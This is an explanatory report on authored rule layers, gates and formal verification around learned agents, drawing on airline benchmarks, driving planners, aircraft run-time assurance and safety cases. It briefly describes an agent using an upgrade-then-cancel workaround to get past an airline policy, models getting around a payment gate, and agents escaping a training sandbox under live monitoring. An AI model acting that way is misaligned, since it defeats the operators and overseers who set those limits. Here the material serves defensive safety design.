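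The library also let a model choose moves in noughts and crosses. The model consistently lost to a program that always took the first free square, and it sometimes chose a square that was already taken. An authored guard could reject illegal moves, but not legal moves that were bad. The named models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, are old, so these failures are weak evidence about current models.

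The model has a larger role in NatBDI (Ichida, Meneguzzi and Cardoso, 2024), which Collier and colleagues describe as a BDI reasoning cycle underpinned by a language model. If a model also judges whether a plan's guard holds, that guard is as fallible as a gate that relies on a model judge. *Generating Plans for Belief-Desire-Intention (BDI) Agents Using Alternating-Time Temporal Logic (ATL)* (2025) instead uses a logic of what agents can bring about, whatever others do, to help generate plans. The plans keep the usual BDI form of a goal, guards and a list of actions, so their conditions remain explicit.

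### Who checks the rules?

A proof that a plan follows a rule does little good if the rule is wrong. He and colleagues compared their rules with each policy clause by clause, which took a few hours per benchmark, but they still found rules to correct and others to add while auditing the results. The 100% figure therefore measures conformance to rules they revised after seeing how agents behaved.

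Some of the rules, as printed, are still looser than they should be:

| Requirement | Printed rule | What it would allow |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation is $100 per passenger for a cancelled flight and $50 for a delayed one | The amount is $100 or $50 per passenger | $100 per passenger for a delay |
| Insurance covers cancellation for health or weather, as in one of the team's own plans | The passenger has insurance | Cancellation by an insured passenger who changed their mind |
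| Basic economy passengers may change cabin but not flights | A change is allowed if the cabin changes | A single call that changes both |
| No destructive deletion commands | The command contains none of four strings, such as "rm -rf" | "rm -r -f", which does the same thing |

None of the airline or retail rules requires the customer to confirm a change, probably because confirmation happens in the conversation and the rules cover only tool calls. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) did count missing confirmations. In its airline tests, 66.3% of an ungated agent's changes broke the policy, but only 36.8% did under a more permissive reading that lets a confirmation cover a batch of changes. The interpretation of one clause therefore accounted for almost half of the apparent violations.

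A verifier can't settle disputes over what a policy allows, and even the researchers' reading of the policy may differ from the benchmark's scoring. In one airline task, an agent upgraded a reservation to business class, which made it eligible for cancellation, and then cancelled it. The benchmark gave the run full credit, but He and colleagues call this a workaround that the policy doesn't permit. Their own printed rules wouldn't prevent it, because after the upgrade an agent could look up the reservation again, confirm that no flight had been flown, and cancel. *PolicyBank* (2026) reports that audits of τ-bench have also found reference answers that contradict the written policy.

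Language models also make errors when they translate policies. Yu and colleagues had a model extract rules five times from each policy, which produced 79 candidate rules for the airline and 53 for the retailer. About 37% of the airline candidates and 13% of the retail ones had structural defects that the researchers' checks repaired or rejected. For example, the model turned the instruction to authenticate the customer first into a rule that blocked every tool until authentication, including the two tools that perform it, so no conversation could have got past that step.

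*Prose2Policy (P2P)* (2026) cites earlier findings that models may invent entities or attributes when they translate policies. But Yu and colleagues didn't have to reject any candidate for naming a nonexistent tool. Their defective rules named real tools but used them wrongly, which is harder to notice. A larger model also made mistakes, including a rule that would have refused every call to the 14 airline tools.

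Simple checks on tool names and arguments found these defects but missed another error. A telecom policy said to check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request. The extracted rule instead prohibited payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is the only time the policy allows them. Yu and colleagues found the error by replaying the rule on recorded conversations, where it blocked 47 of 49 payment requests in successful runs.

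Replay works well for catching rules that block too much, because they refuse calls in runs that went well. Rules that permit too much are more worrying for a safety case, but they cause no such refusals, so they can pass both the structural checks and the replay. Customers also have little reason to complain about them.

Several methods can help find such gaps, but each has limits. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) checks that every requirement has at least one corresponding rule, but that rule may be too weak. *MANTRA* (2026) uses a solver to compare generated checks with a separate model of the procedure and returns an example where they conflict, but it can't detect a misunderstanding that both share. Another method translates the formula back into English and asks a model to compare it with the original. However, *Advocate for Complete Benchmarks for Formal Reasoning*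 (2025) argues that no automated system can confirm a translation with high certainty, and that experts may need time to find the errors in a plausible one.

People make these mistakes too. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) draws its list of error types partly from a 2008 study of 604,000 faulty translations by students. The list includes a missing "not" and an "if-then" written backwards. The published formula for the Highway Code's rule 170 has a fault close to a backwards "if-then", because it doesn't forbid entering without a safe gap.

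Models may also translate better than older tests suggested. *Do LLMs Really Struggle at NL-FOL Translation?* (2025) argues that flaws in two common datasets may have led researchers to misjudge the models' ability. In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026), a model wrote 16 rules from the τ²-bench airline policy in a single attempt, and they gave the expected verdict in 32 of 33 hand-written tests. Such tests can expose a rule that is too loose, but only if someone thought to include a forbidden call that the rule allows.

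## Can authored decision layers compete with open-ended learned agents?

Authored decision layers can compete with learned agents on tasks that their authors understood well enough to write down, and authored checks have improved some of the best learned driving systems. But authored layers can't match the range of tasks that a language-model agent can attempt. Which system is better depends on each one's coverage (the share of tasks it can attempt), how well it performs those tasks, what it costs to write and maintain, and how much damage its mistakes do.

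Driving is the best direct comparison because researchers have tested hand-authored and learned planners on the same recorded traffic. A planner decides the car's path and speed for the next few seconds. Nobody verified the authored planners in these tests the way the Liverpool group verified the Executive, so their scores are evidence of performance, not guarantees.

### The 2023 nuPlan result

The nuPlan simulator draws on 1,300 hours of real driving. In its closed-loop tests, a planner controls a car for 15 seconds and receives a score from 0 to 100 for progress, comfort, keeping to the speed limit and similar qualities. A collision that is the planner's fault usually reduces the score to zero.

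Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, tested several learned planners against the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a rule for following other cars that was already more than twenty years old:

acceleration = a × [1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s\*/s)²]

Here v is the car's speed, v₀ its target speed, s the distance to the car in front, s\* the safety margin and a the maximum acceleration. The exponent δ controls how sharply the car eases off as it approaches its target speed. With δ = 4, a car at half its target speed, with a gap of twice the safety margin, accelerates at 69% of the maximum. If the gap shrinks to the safety margin, the car brakes gently.

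IDM scored 77 in traffic that reacts to the car, and the best earlier learned planner scored 72. Dauner and colleagues then built PDM-Closed, which scored 92. It applies IDM at five target speeds and three positions across the lane, simulates the 15 resulting paths and selects the best.

An early version of PDM-Hybrid, which combines rules with a neural network, won that year's nuPlan challenge. The network adjusts only the part of the path more than two seconds ahead, and nuPlan's controller uses only the first two seconds, so the rules determine how the car drives. The network improved a separate score for predicting what the human driver had done.

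### How the scores have changed

Learned planners have since caught up, and hybrids now lead. The table combines scores from *Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues, 2026) and *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (Look, 2026). The first two score columns cover Val14, a set of 1,118 nuPlan scenarios, and the last covers interPlan, a set of 80 unusual ones.

| Planner | Type | Val14, replayed traffic | Val14, reactive traffic | interPlan |
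|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed (2023) | Authored | 92.8 | 92.1 | 41.2 |
| FlowDrive (2025) | Learned | 91.2 | 85.4 | 37.0 |
| CaRL (2025) | Learned | 91.3 | 90.6 | – |
| GIGAFLOW (2025) | Learned | – | 93.8 | – |
| FlowDrive\* (2025) | Learned, with authored post-processing | 94.8 | 93.0 | 44.1 |
| Mosaic (2026) | Authored choice between FlowDrive\* and PDM-Closed | 95.6 | 94.2 | 54.1 |

GIGAFLOW learned by driving against copies of itself in simulation, without using nuPlan's data, yet it beat the rule-based planner PDM-Closed in reactive traffic. The claim that rule-based planners beat learned ones on this benchmark is therefore out of date.

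The benchmark may also overstate how well the rules perform. The other cars in reactive traffic follow IDM, the model PDM-Closed is based on, and PDM-Closed selects paths with a formula that closely resembles nuPlan's own score. *nuPlan-R* (2025) replaced the traffic with more realistic simulated drivers, and both the rule-based planners and a hybrid scored lower.

Test14-hard has the opposite bias. *Flow Matching-Based Autonomous Driving Planning with Advanced Interactive Behavior Modeling* (2025) describes it as the 272 scenarios on which the rule-based PDM did worst. PDM-Closed still scored 75.2 on them in reactive traffic, compared with 69.2 for Diffusion Planner, a purely learned system. In replayed traffic, Diffusion Planner scored 76.0 and PDM-Closed scored 65.1.

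On interPlan, the two planners inside Mosaic have different weaknesses. In dense traffic, PDM-Closed scored 62 and FlowDrive\* scored 39. When a pedestrian stepped into the road, PDM-Closed scored 54 and FlowDrive\* scored 78. These differences are large, but each figure covers only ten scenarios, so small differences would mean little.

### Where Mosaic's safety gain came from

Mosaic's authored layer works much like the gates described earlier. At each step, the two planners each generate a path. A checker rejects any path predicted to cause a collision within two seconds, assuming that other road users keep their current speed and direction. The layer then scores the remaining paths and picks the best, or brakes hard if none remains. Le Large and colleagues trace this design partly to BDI agents. Each planner also has an invocation condition that resembles a guard.

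They also removed parts of the system to find out what each contributed:

| Configuration | At-fault collisions in 1,118 scenarios | Score, reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Both planners, no checker | 40 | 92.8 |
| PDM-Closed with its original check | 25 | 92.2 |
| FlowDrive\* with its original check | 25 | 93.0 |
| PDM-Closed with Mosaic's checker | 17 | 92.4 |
| FlowDrive\* with Mosaic's checker | 15 | 93.4 |
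| Both planners with Mosaic's checker | 16 | 94.2 |

Once the checker was in place, combining the planners didn't reduce collisions further. The safety gain came from a stricter check, which worked at every speed and braked about twice as hard as the planners' own checks. Those operated only below 5 metres per second. Unlike many of the gates around language-model agents, the stricter check didn't lower the score, partly because when it rejected one planner's path, the other planner usually had an acceptable one. Both planners failed the check in only 0.12% of steps.

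The team attributes 12 of the remaining 16 collisions to flaws in the benchmark, such as scenarios that begin just before an unavoidable crash. The other four reflect noisy perception or the assumption that other road users don't change speed or direction.

### Same beliefs, different planner

nuPlan gives every planner perfect information about nearby objects and a detailed map. Real cars have to rely on learned perception, and Look tested whether authored planners still work with it. UniAD is a 2023 driving model that contains both learned perception and a learned planner. Look kept the perception, replaced the planner with each of 16 textbook methods in turn, and ran them in HUGSIM, a simulator that generates realistic camera images.

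Nine of the 16 scored higher than UniAD's planner and seven scored lower. The best one searches for a path the car can physically drive, then optimises the car's movements along it. It raised the score from 32.0 to 41.8, although Look had not tuned it for HUGSIM.

The results varied with what the other cars did. UniAD's planner hit a stationary car in 31 of 80 scenarios, and the best textbook planner did so in 13. Against cars that steered towards it, the textbook planner did no better than UniAD's. UniAD's forecasts don't include such turns, so the textbook planner was making sensible choices based on wrong forecasts.

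The experiment also partly separates errors in beliefs from errors in choices. UniAD's planner hit a car in 182 runs. In 31 of them, the textbook planner completed the route using the same perception, so the learned choices were at fault. In another 131, both planners hit a car, and Look's results don't show whether the beliefs or the choices were at fault.

However, UniAD is an old model to compare against. WA-JEPA, a 2026 learned model with its own perception, scored 44.9 on the same scenarios. HUGSIM also doesn't penalise driving in the oncoming lane, which makes it easier to get around an obstacle.

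No textbook planner was best everywhere either. The one that did best on HUGSIM scored 81.6 on Val14 in replayed traffic, while a simpler method that follows the planned route scored 90.0. Choosing the right authored method for each setting is therefore part of the work of authoring.

### What companies put on the road

Companies with large driving programmes mostly combine learned drivers with explicit checks. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a generative model that proposes paths and a separate onboard validation layer that verifies them. The model also produces explicit lists of objects and road features, which make its proposals easier to check.

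Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, defended this arrangement in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). He argued that even the best models hallucinate, and that in a car you can't undo the result by reloading a page.

According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), the validation layer that checks each path against physical limits and traffic laws is itself "AI-based" and uses techniques such as reinforcement learning, so it is not purely authored. For example, it may use an exact rule to limit braking force but a model to judge collision risk. Waymo doesn't explain which checks use rules and which use models, so outsiders can't tell which ones have the guarantees an authored gate can provide.

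Waymo reports that its cars have less than a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers. This is the company's own figure, and it covers the complete system, so it doesn't show how much the validation layer contributes.

Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving technology, gives authored rules a clearer role by using them for safety alongside a learned driving policy. Mobileye's *CES 2025* describes training this policy in a simulation full of other agents. The company's chief executive, Amnon Shashua, claims in Techtime's *Mobileye Develops a “Social Intelligence” Layer for Autonomous Driving Systems* that it can run a billion hours of this training overnight. Mobileye puts safety rules that "don't need to be learned", as *Compound AI* describes them, into a separate formal model called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS).

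RSS assumes that other drivers will behave as badly as its stated limits allow, rather than predicting what they will do. It then defines safe distances and the proper response when a distance becomes unsafe. Mobileye claims that a car following these rules will never cause an accident through its driving decisions. It treats perception errors separately and measures how often they occur. Fisher and colleagues made almost the same division between an agent's choices and the accuracy of its beliefs.

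The limits in RSS determine how useful the car is. On a residential street lined with parked cars, a child on a fast electric bike might appear at any moment. A car that always allowed for this would crawl along and block traffic, so someone has to decide how much risk is reasonable.

Mobileye also combines fallible components in a scheme that Mobileye's *Driving AI* describes. A Primary system proposes a path, a Guardian judges it, and a Fallback supplies another if the Guardian rejects the first. Suppose each is wrong 1% of the time and their errors are independent. The combination then fails in three cases:

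| Primary | Guardian | Fallback | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrongly accepts | Not used | 0.0100% |
| Wrong | Correctly rejects | Wrong | 0.0099% |
| Right | Wrongly rejects | Wrong | 0.0099% |

The total failure rate is about 0.03%, or one in 3,400 instead of one in 100. Mobileye's general result assumes that the failures are independent. If fog makes all three fail at once, most of the benefit disappears.

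General Motors has adopted a similar design. GM's *Compound AI* describes learned path generation with guardrails for physics, drivable space and safety margins.

### Which decisions in a software port could someone list?

Software agents face a much wider range of choices than self-driving cars do. Suppose an agent has to port Bun, a program for running JavaScript that was first written in Zig, to Rust. In Zig, programmers decide when to release memory. Rust's compiler normally rejects code unless it can determine which part of the program is responsible for each piece of memory. The agent therefore can't translate line by line and has to redesign some of the code.

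| Decision | Could a plan library include it? |
|---|---|
| Which files the agent may change | Yes, as a list of folders |
| When to run the tests | Yes, after each translated module |
| Whether to delete a failing test | Yes, never without a person's approval |
| When to publish the new version | Yes, only after the tests pass and a person agrees |
| How to restructure data that two parts of the program both change | Only as general advice |
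| Why a test fails one time in fifty | No, because the cause is unknown until someone finds it |
| Whether to preserve an old bug that users now rely on | Only for bugs that someone has already identified |

An author could write a plan with a trigger, a guard and steps that begins "when a test fails, find the cause", but finding the cause is nearly all of the work. The authored layer can control how the port proceeds without being able to carry it out.

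This example also weakens the idea that engineers need to author only the consequential choices. Publishing the port is a consequential choice, and a gate can block it. But a badly placed line in one of thousands of functions could expose users' data, and the agent's decision to write that line looks the same as its decisions to write the harmless lines around it. In the airline examples, the harm occurred in a tool call that engineers could write a rule for, but in a port it may be in the code itself, where tests and code review have to find it.

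### A BDI agent with a learned voice

Lilobot, a system for training volunteers at a Dutch children's helpline, shows how authored control and open-ended language can work together. It plays a child who is being bullied at school. Trainees have to build trust, clarify the child's story, agree on a goal, work towards it and wrap up the conversation. The child may leave if a trainee skips one of these phases.

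The original Lilobot is a BDI agent. It matches each message from the trainee to one of a list of intents, such as asking how the child feels. The intent changes the child's beliefs, for example about whether the trainee can be trusted. The agent then picks a reply from four hand-written alternatives. If no intent matches, it gives a stock reply based on the child's current goal, which may have little to do with what the trainee wrote.

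Al Owayyed, Denga and Brinkman (2025), in *Controlled Yet Natural*, kept the BDI agent and added a language model, Llama 3.2, in three places:

1. The model matches the trainee's message to an intent, using the most similar of more than 2,000 labelled examples.
2. After the BDI agent has updated its beliefs and selected a response, the model rewords it to fit the conversation.
3. If no intent matches, the model writes a reply itself.

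In a small test with 12 messages containing 14 intents, the language model recognised all 14, the older software 12 and the median human coder 13. Thirty-seven people recruited online then played the counsellor with each version for 15 minutes, and 26 preferred the hybrid. On a scale from −3 to 3, their average attitude towards the virtual child was 0.86 with the hybrid and 0.13 with the original. The hybrid also seemed more human to them, but the evidence that it was more engaging was weak.

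The paper concludes that the hybrid maintained control over the structure of the conversation. The design makes that plausible, but the experiment measured only what users thought of the child, not whether the child still enforced the phases or whether trainees learned more. The third use of the model is the riskiest, because the model's reply goes to the trainee without passing through the BDI agent. The child's beliefs also don't change on that turn, so a trainee who shows empathy in an unexpected way may get a warm answer while the agent's trust in them stays the same.

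### What authoring costs

The helpline trainer also gives some idea of how much people have to write. Lilobot has 38 intents, supported by the 2,000 examples, and a set of replies for each response. A language model can reduce the work of writing variations, but Al Owayyed and colleagues still needed people to design the beliefs, goals and phases.

Authored rules take more work to maintain as they begin to interact. The early Executive's 23 plans form 253 pairs, and RoTRA's 313 road rules form 48,828. Most pairs never conflict, but someone has to check this again whenever a rule changes. For a small agent, a model checker can do much of that work, which is an advantage over reviewing the rules by hand.

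Waymo found that specialised modules, such as one for detecting pedestrians and another for traffic lights, became unmaintainable at scale, and it now prefers a few large models. These examples are perception modules, and Waymo kept a separate layer to check the result, so the finding is a weaker argument against rules than it is often taken to be. Learned systems also need maintenance, since engineers have to collect data, retrain the model and repeat their tests.

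### How strong is each side's case?

Supporters of authored layers can point out that many high-stakes organisations have already done much of the authoring. The helpline had five phases, Navy pilots had a landing checklist, and airlines had written rules on refunds. These rules exist because the organisations don't want even skilled people to improvise in such cases. An authored layer can also be small. Mosaic's checker prevents collisions without encoding how to drive well, and it works with planners written by others.

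Developers of language-model agents are also adding explicit control structures. Fan and Lan found that developers have rebuilt many mechanisms from older architectures in these agents, often without borrowing directly from those architectures. They don't claim that the older mechanisms improve performance, so their finding shows only that developers keep finding a use for them. Agiollo and Omicini, however, support an earlier warning that developers increasingly treat explicit beliefs and goals as unnecessary. They think this makes intelligent systems harder to engineer.

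One argument for learned agents is that people who follow written procedures also use judgement that nobody wrote down, as the trouble with a "safe gap" showed. Waymo uses a language model trained on images to recognise situations such as a burning vehicle beside a clear lane. Engineers could add a rule for burning vehicles, but the next strange scene would need another. A general model that handles thousands of such cases adequately may be safer overall than a library of written procedures that handles fifty perfectly.

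Users may also abandon a restricted system. An assistant that refuses a task outside its library breaks no rules, but the user may then give the task to an unrestricted agent, which the authored rules don't cover. Still, users' preference for an agent isn't always good evidence of its value, because other people may bear some of the risk. Someone who buys a faster, less cautious car, for example, also puts pedestrians at risk.

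On the present evidence, the opponents are right about coverage. No plan library could have carried out the port, and even in driving the leading systems use learned components. But the driving results still favour putting an authored check around a learned planner over using either alone, at least where engineers can state the danger in terms of distance and time. For open-ended software work, the case for such checks is strong for identifiable actions such as payments, deletions and publication, and much weaker for the work between them.

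### What would a fair test look like?

A fair test would give an authored agent, a learned agent and a hybrid the same tasks, information and tools. The hybrid should use the same model as the learned agent, so that any difference between the two comes from the authored part. *Learning from Mistakes* (2026) excluded driving planners that rely heavily on authored corrections, because the corrections make it hard to isolate what the learned planner can do. That is sensible for a study of learning, but a buyer needs results with and without the corrections.

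The tasks should come from real demand, not from a set of cases that one type of agent is known to fail, such as Test14-hard. The rule writers should finish their rules before they see the tasks. A task that the authored agent can't attempt should count as incomplete instead of being dropped from the average. Halfway through, the organisers could change a policy or a tool and record how many hours each team needs to adapt.

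The test also has to penalize violations. nuPlan's penalty is small, because a crash can at most reduce one scenario's score to zero. A planner that crashes in one of 100 scenarios and drives perfectly in the rest therefore scores 99, ahead of one that never crashes but scores 98 because its driving is slightly jerky.

Suppose instead that a completed task is worth 1, each violation costs L, and authoring has a cost per task. Then

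net value = share completed − L × share with a violation − authoring cost

With invented but plausible figures, the best agent depends on L:

| Agent | Completed | Violations | Authoring cost | Net value, L = 1 | Net value, L = 20 | Net value, L = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | 80% | 2% | 0 | **0.78** | 0.40 | −3.20 |
| Hybrid | 75% | 0.2% | 0.02 | 0.73 | **0.69** | 0.33 |
| Authored | 57% | 0% | 0.05 | 0.52 | 0.52 | **0.52** |

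The learned agent is best if one violation cancels out fewer than about four completed tasks, the authored agent is best if it cancels out more than about 105, and the hybrid is best in between. People will disagree about this number, L, so the organisers should publish the results for a range of values. They would also need many runs. A test of 100 tasks is far too small to distinguish a violation rate of 0.2% from zero, because a hybrid with that rate would have about an 82% chance of finishing all 100 without a violation.

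## What would a regulator or a safety case accept as evidence?

A proof can support part of a safety case for a hybrid agent, but the rest needs tests, inspections and records from service. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as applying to deployment in a given context, so a gate that is good enough for paying a firm's regular suppliers may not be for trading shares.

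### A safety case for a payments assistant

Suppose a firm wants a language-model agent to pay bills from its 40 approved suppliers. A hand-authored gate compares the account number in each proposed payment with the firm's list, and allows each supplier at most 500 a day. The agent also sends about 200 emails a day, and a second model blocks any that seem to contain personal data.

The top claim is that the assistant is acceptably safe for this work. The firm has to say what "acceptably" means, and it decides on no payments to unlisted accounts, a loss of at most 20,000 in a day, and no more than one leak of personal data a year. The argument then needs several sub-claims:

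| Sub-claim | Main evidence | Can a proof carry it? |
|---|---|---|
| The gate never allows a payment to an unlisted account or above the limit | Formal verification of the gate's code | Yes |
| These are the rules the firm needs | Review by finance staff, replay of past payments, test payments that the gate should refuse | No |
| The gate's list and records are right | Two people approve each change to the list; staff compare the gate's log with the bank statement every day | Partly; it can show that the gate records every payment it allows |
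| Every payment goes through the gate | Only the gate has the bank password; testers try to get around it | Only for a model of the firm's systems |
| Personal data almost never leaves the firm | Tests on realistic emails and on emails that attackers might write | No |
| A refused payment does little harm | Staff see every refusal the same day and can pay the bill themselves | No |
| The remaining risk is acceptable | A calculation of the worst loss, and a decision by the directors | The calculation, but not the decision |

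The firm can use the proof about the gate to establish, without testing the language model, that an assistant completely fooled by an attacker can pay out at most 40 × 500 = 20,000 in a day. But this limit holds only if every payment goes through the gate. An assistant that found another copy of the bank password could empty the account. The firm could therefore keep no more than 20,000 in the account and top it up only after the daily comparison with the bank statement. This would protect the firm even if the gate failed, which a second proof about the gate's code wouldn't do.

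The comparison would reveal a payment that bypassed the gate, because the payment would be missing from the gate's log. Someone would also have to compare the payments with the deliveries to discover that the assistant had paid an approved supplier for goods that never arrived.

The claim about personal data is the hardest to support. If 3,000 independent test emails contained no leaks, the firm could claim with 95% confidence only that at most about 0.1% of emails leak personal data. At 200 emails a day, that limit still allows a leak every five days on average. To support a limit of one leak a year, over 250 working days, the firm would need about 150,000 independent test emails without a leak, and even those wouldn't cover an attacker who chose the wording. It would probably be easier to change the design so that the assistant can send only a few fixed messages or a person approves each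 email.

If the firm replaces the language model, testers have to repeat their attempts to bypass the gate, because a more capable model may find a way around it that the old one missed.

### Two ways to assure aircraft software

Aviation authorities have traditionally relied on design-time assurance, in which a developer shows before flight that the software meets its requirements. The main standard for airborne software, DO-178C, requires more rigorous evidence when a failure would be more dangerous. A 2011 supplement, DO-333, explains how developers can use formal methods, including model checking, to provide some of that evidence. A BDI agent suits this approach because an engineer can trace a requirement to particular plans, which a neural network doesn't have.

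ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), usually called F3269, offers run-time assurance as an alternative or an addition. It lets an unmanned aircraft use a "complex function", meaning any component that hasn't gone through the accepted assurance process, such as a learned policy. The designer surrounds this function with four components that do need assurance:

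| Component | What it does |
|---|---|
| Input manager | Checks incoming data before the other three use it |
| Safety monitor | Detects when the complex function is leading the aircraft towards an unsafe state |
| Switch | Passes on the output of either the complex function or a recovery function |
| Recovery function | Keeps the aircraft within set limits, and returns control if possible |

This is the Simplex arrangement with explicit requirements for its inputs. *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems*, a 2020 presentation by Collins Aerospace, suggests ideally using formal methods to verify the surrounding architecture. The learned component may still behave unexpectedly, but that shouldn't affect safety.

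One of the standard's examples is a generic system for avoiding collisions with the ground. In a piloted aircraft, the unassured function is the pilot, who is licensed but may still be disoriented or unconscious near the ground.

F3269 also requires the designer to work out where the protection applies. In words, the formula is:

coverage = (conditions where some recovery function works) ∩ (conditions where some monitor works)

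Suppose a drone has an emergency landing procedure that works below 300 feet and a parachute that works above 200 feet. Together they cover every height. But if the monitor can detect misbehaviour only below 1,000 feet, nothing would trigger the parachute above that height, so the designer must ensure that nobody relies on the system there.

The limits must also allow for reaction time. If the drone must stay at least 100 feet above the ground, descends at 20 feet per second and needs three seconds to detect the problem and stop its descent, the recovery function has to take over by 160 feet. A larger margin is safer but interrupts more harmless flights. ASTM makes the safety limits mandatory but only recommends that designers set an acceptable rate of false alarms. Buyers should therefore ask for that rate, just as they should ask how often a software gate blocks permitted actions.

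The input manager can reject a compass heading of 400° or detect that two sensors disagree, but errors in learned perception are harder to catch. If a classifier misses a pedestrian, "no pedestrian" is still a valid output. F3269 works best when the monitor can rely on information that doesn't come from the learned component, such as a terrain map and an independently measured position.

### What is the standard's official standing?

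ASTM lists the 2021 edition of F3269 as active, but F3269 is an industry standard, and a developer who follows it doesn't automatically get approval to fly. According to its text, there was no accepted formal guidance for certifying commercial unmanned aircraft with complex functions when the committee wrote it. An employee of the US Federal Aviation Administration helped write *ASTM F3269*, a paper by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues on the thinking behind the revision. The regulator's staff therefore took part in the discussion, but that isn't official acceptance.

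The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has concentrated on how developers build and train the learned component. In its March 2024 concept paper on machine learning that assists people or works in a team with them, EASA asks for "learning assurance", which includes evidence about the training data, the learning process and the conditions in which the system will operate. EASA opened a consultation on proposed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025, but neither the proposal nor the concept paper is binding.

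Learning assurance gives reasons to expect a classifier to work well in the conditions it was designed for, while run-time assurance limits the harm if it doesn't. A drone that avoids people by recognising them in camera images needs learning assurance even if it has a verified recovery function, because the monitor that triggers recovery may have no better way to detect a person.

### The test for a self-driving car

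No single proof could meet the test in Great Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024. To be authorised, a car must be able to drive itself safely and legally, where "legally" means with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. The government must also prepare a statement of safety principles, which must aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and for their use to improve road safety overall.

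A verified junction agent could contribute to the part about legality. Its proof shows that the agent never enters while it believes a road user is in the way. The manufacturer would still need tests of how often the agent is wrong about this, and evidence from complete journeys to compare the car with a careful driver. That comparison also allows a car to make some mistakes that a careful driver wouldn't if it avoids enough others, but the formula for the junction rule can't express this trade-off.

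### Certifying a system layer by layer

The method Fisher and colleagues propose for verifying autonomous systems also gives an assessor a way to organise the evidence. Engineers model-check the agent, then combine the result with analysis of the rest of the system, as in the rescue-robot example. They go back to the model of the agent if the agent changes, and revise the argument that connects the agent to the world if they learn something new about the environment.

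This shows the assessor which evidence is no longer valid. If an aircraft manufacturer discovers that a sensor misses intruders more often than expected, the proof about the agent's choices remains valid, but the claim that the aircraft avoids intruders needs a new calculation.

In 2021, Fisher, Viviana Mascardi and other researchers proposed a certification framework that separates reactions, rules and principles. Reactions are low-level responses, such as holding a commanded turn. Rules cover what regulations require in ordinary situations, such as turning right in a head-on encounter. Principles apply when no rule applies or the rules conflict, so an aircraft might turn left if turning right would cause a collision. Control analysis suits the reactions, and model checking suits the rules. Model checking can also test whether an agent follows a ranking of principles, but regulators and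 the public have to choose the ranking.

None of the studies of the Executive, the satellite or the road agents described earlier reports that an authority accepted agent model checking as evidence, though this may have happened elsewhere. DO-333 gives developers a recognised way to present model-checking results, but it was written for software in general, so a developer would still have to persuade the authority that properties about an agent's beliefs are the right ones to check.

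Some regulators have shown interest in inspectable agents. Luckcuck and colleagues cite principles, written with help from staff of the UK's nuclear regulator, under which a robot's autonomous components "should be as transparent and verifiable as possible". Their design lets an inspector give the agent an instruction it ought to refuse. An inspector might ask why the rover can't go to a certain waypoint. The agent would try to find a plan without moving the rover, then answer that the waypoint is too close to a drum of radioactive waste.

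Each question tests only one instruction, so questioning the agent gives much weaker evidence than exhaustive model checking. But the inspector chooses the question and doesn't have to trust the developers' list of properties. If the agent agreed to an instruction that everyone had forgotten to prohibit, the inspector would have found a missing requirement.

### Guaranteed safe AI

In 2024, David Dalrymple and colleagues set out a more ambitious programme called guaranteed safe AI. Its world model describes mathematically how an AI system affects its surroundings, its safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and its verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification in the world model. The guarantee may be a limit on the probability of harm.

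The cap on payments is a small example. Each payment in the world model adds its amount to the day's total, and the specification limits that total to 500. Verification is easy because both rules fit on one line.

The main objection is that for most AI systems, the world model and the specification are the hard parts. Andrew Dickson argued in a 2024 essay that a proof is about symbols, and that the threats people worry about most involve parts of the world too complicated to model accurately. For instance, nobody could write down how every email an assistant sends will affect its readers, or state in a formula which of those effects are harmful, and a verifier can't supply either one.

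Supporters can reply that a world model can allow for many possible outcomes and still support a proof, as long as the real outcome is among them, and that it can start with a narrow task. The Liverpool group's environment models were permissive in this way, but they worked because the properties being proved were about the agent's choices. To show that two aircraft stayed 500 feet apart, the team needed a physical model, and their first one overstated the separation.

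A permissive world model may also make the proof fail. If the model allows any pedestrian to step out at any moment, engineers can prove that a car will never hit one only if the car barely moves. Guaranteed safe AI is therefore most promising where engineers can find limits on the world that are both true and tight enough to be useful. Payments and access to a computer network are better candidates than conversations.

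### OpenAI's safety cases for training

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally, these documents would be safety cases. OpenAI called this an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

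The statement covers training, and The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that it excludes both internal and external deployment. The payments case is about deployment, but the two have to answer similar questions:

| Question | Payments assistant | OpenAI's guidelines for training |
|---|---|---|
| What must not happen? | Payments that break exact rules, and leaks of personal data | Misaligned actions, such as escaping the test environment |
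| Can the agent get around the barrier? | Only the gate has the bank password, and testers look for other routes | Testers use versions of the model in training to attack the sandbox and every service it could reach |
| Can anyone trust the record? | Staff compare the gate's log with the bank statement | Storage that nobody can overwrite holds the agents' transcripts |
| What happens when something goes wrong? | The gate refuses the payment | A live monitor alerts a person and can pause the run |
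| Who accepts the remaining risk? | The firm's directors | Senior managers, including the heads of research and safety |

The Chinese technology site IT之家 adds, in *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, that each of these managers should be able to veto a run, and that a run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges an urgent alert in time.

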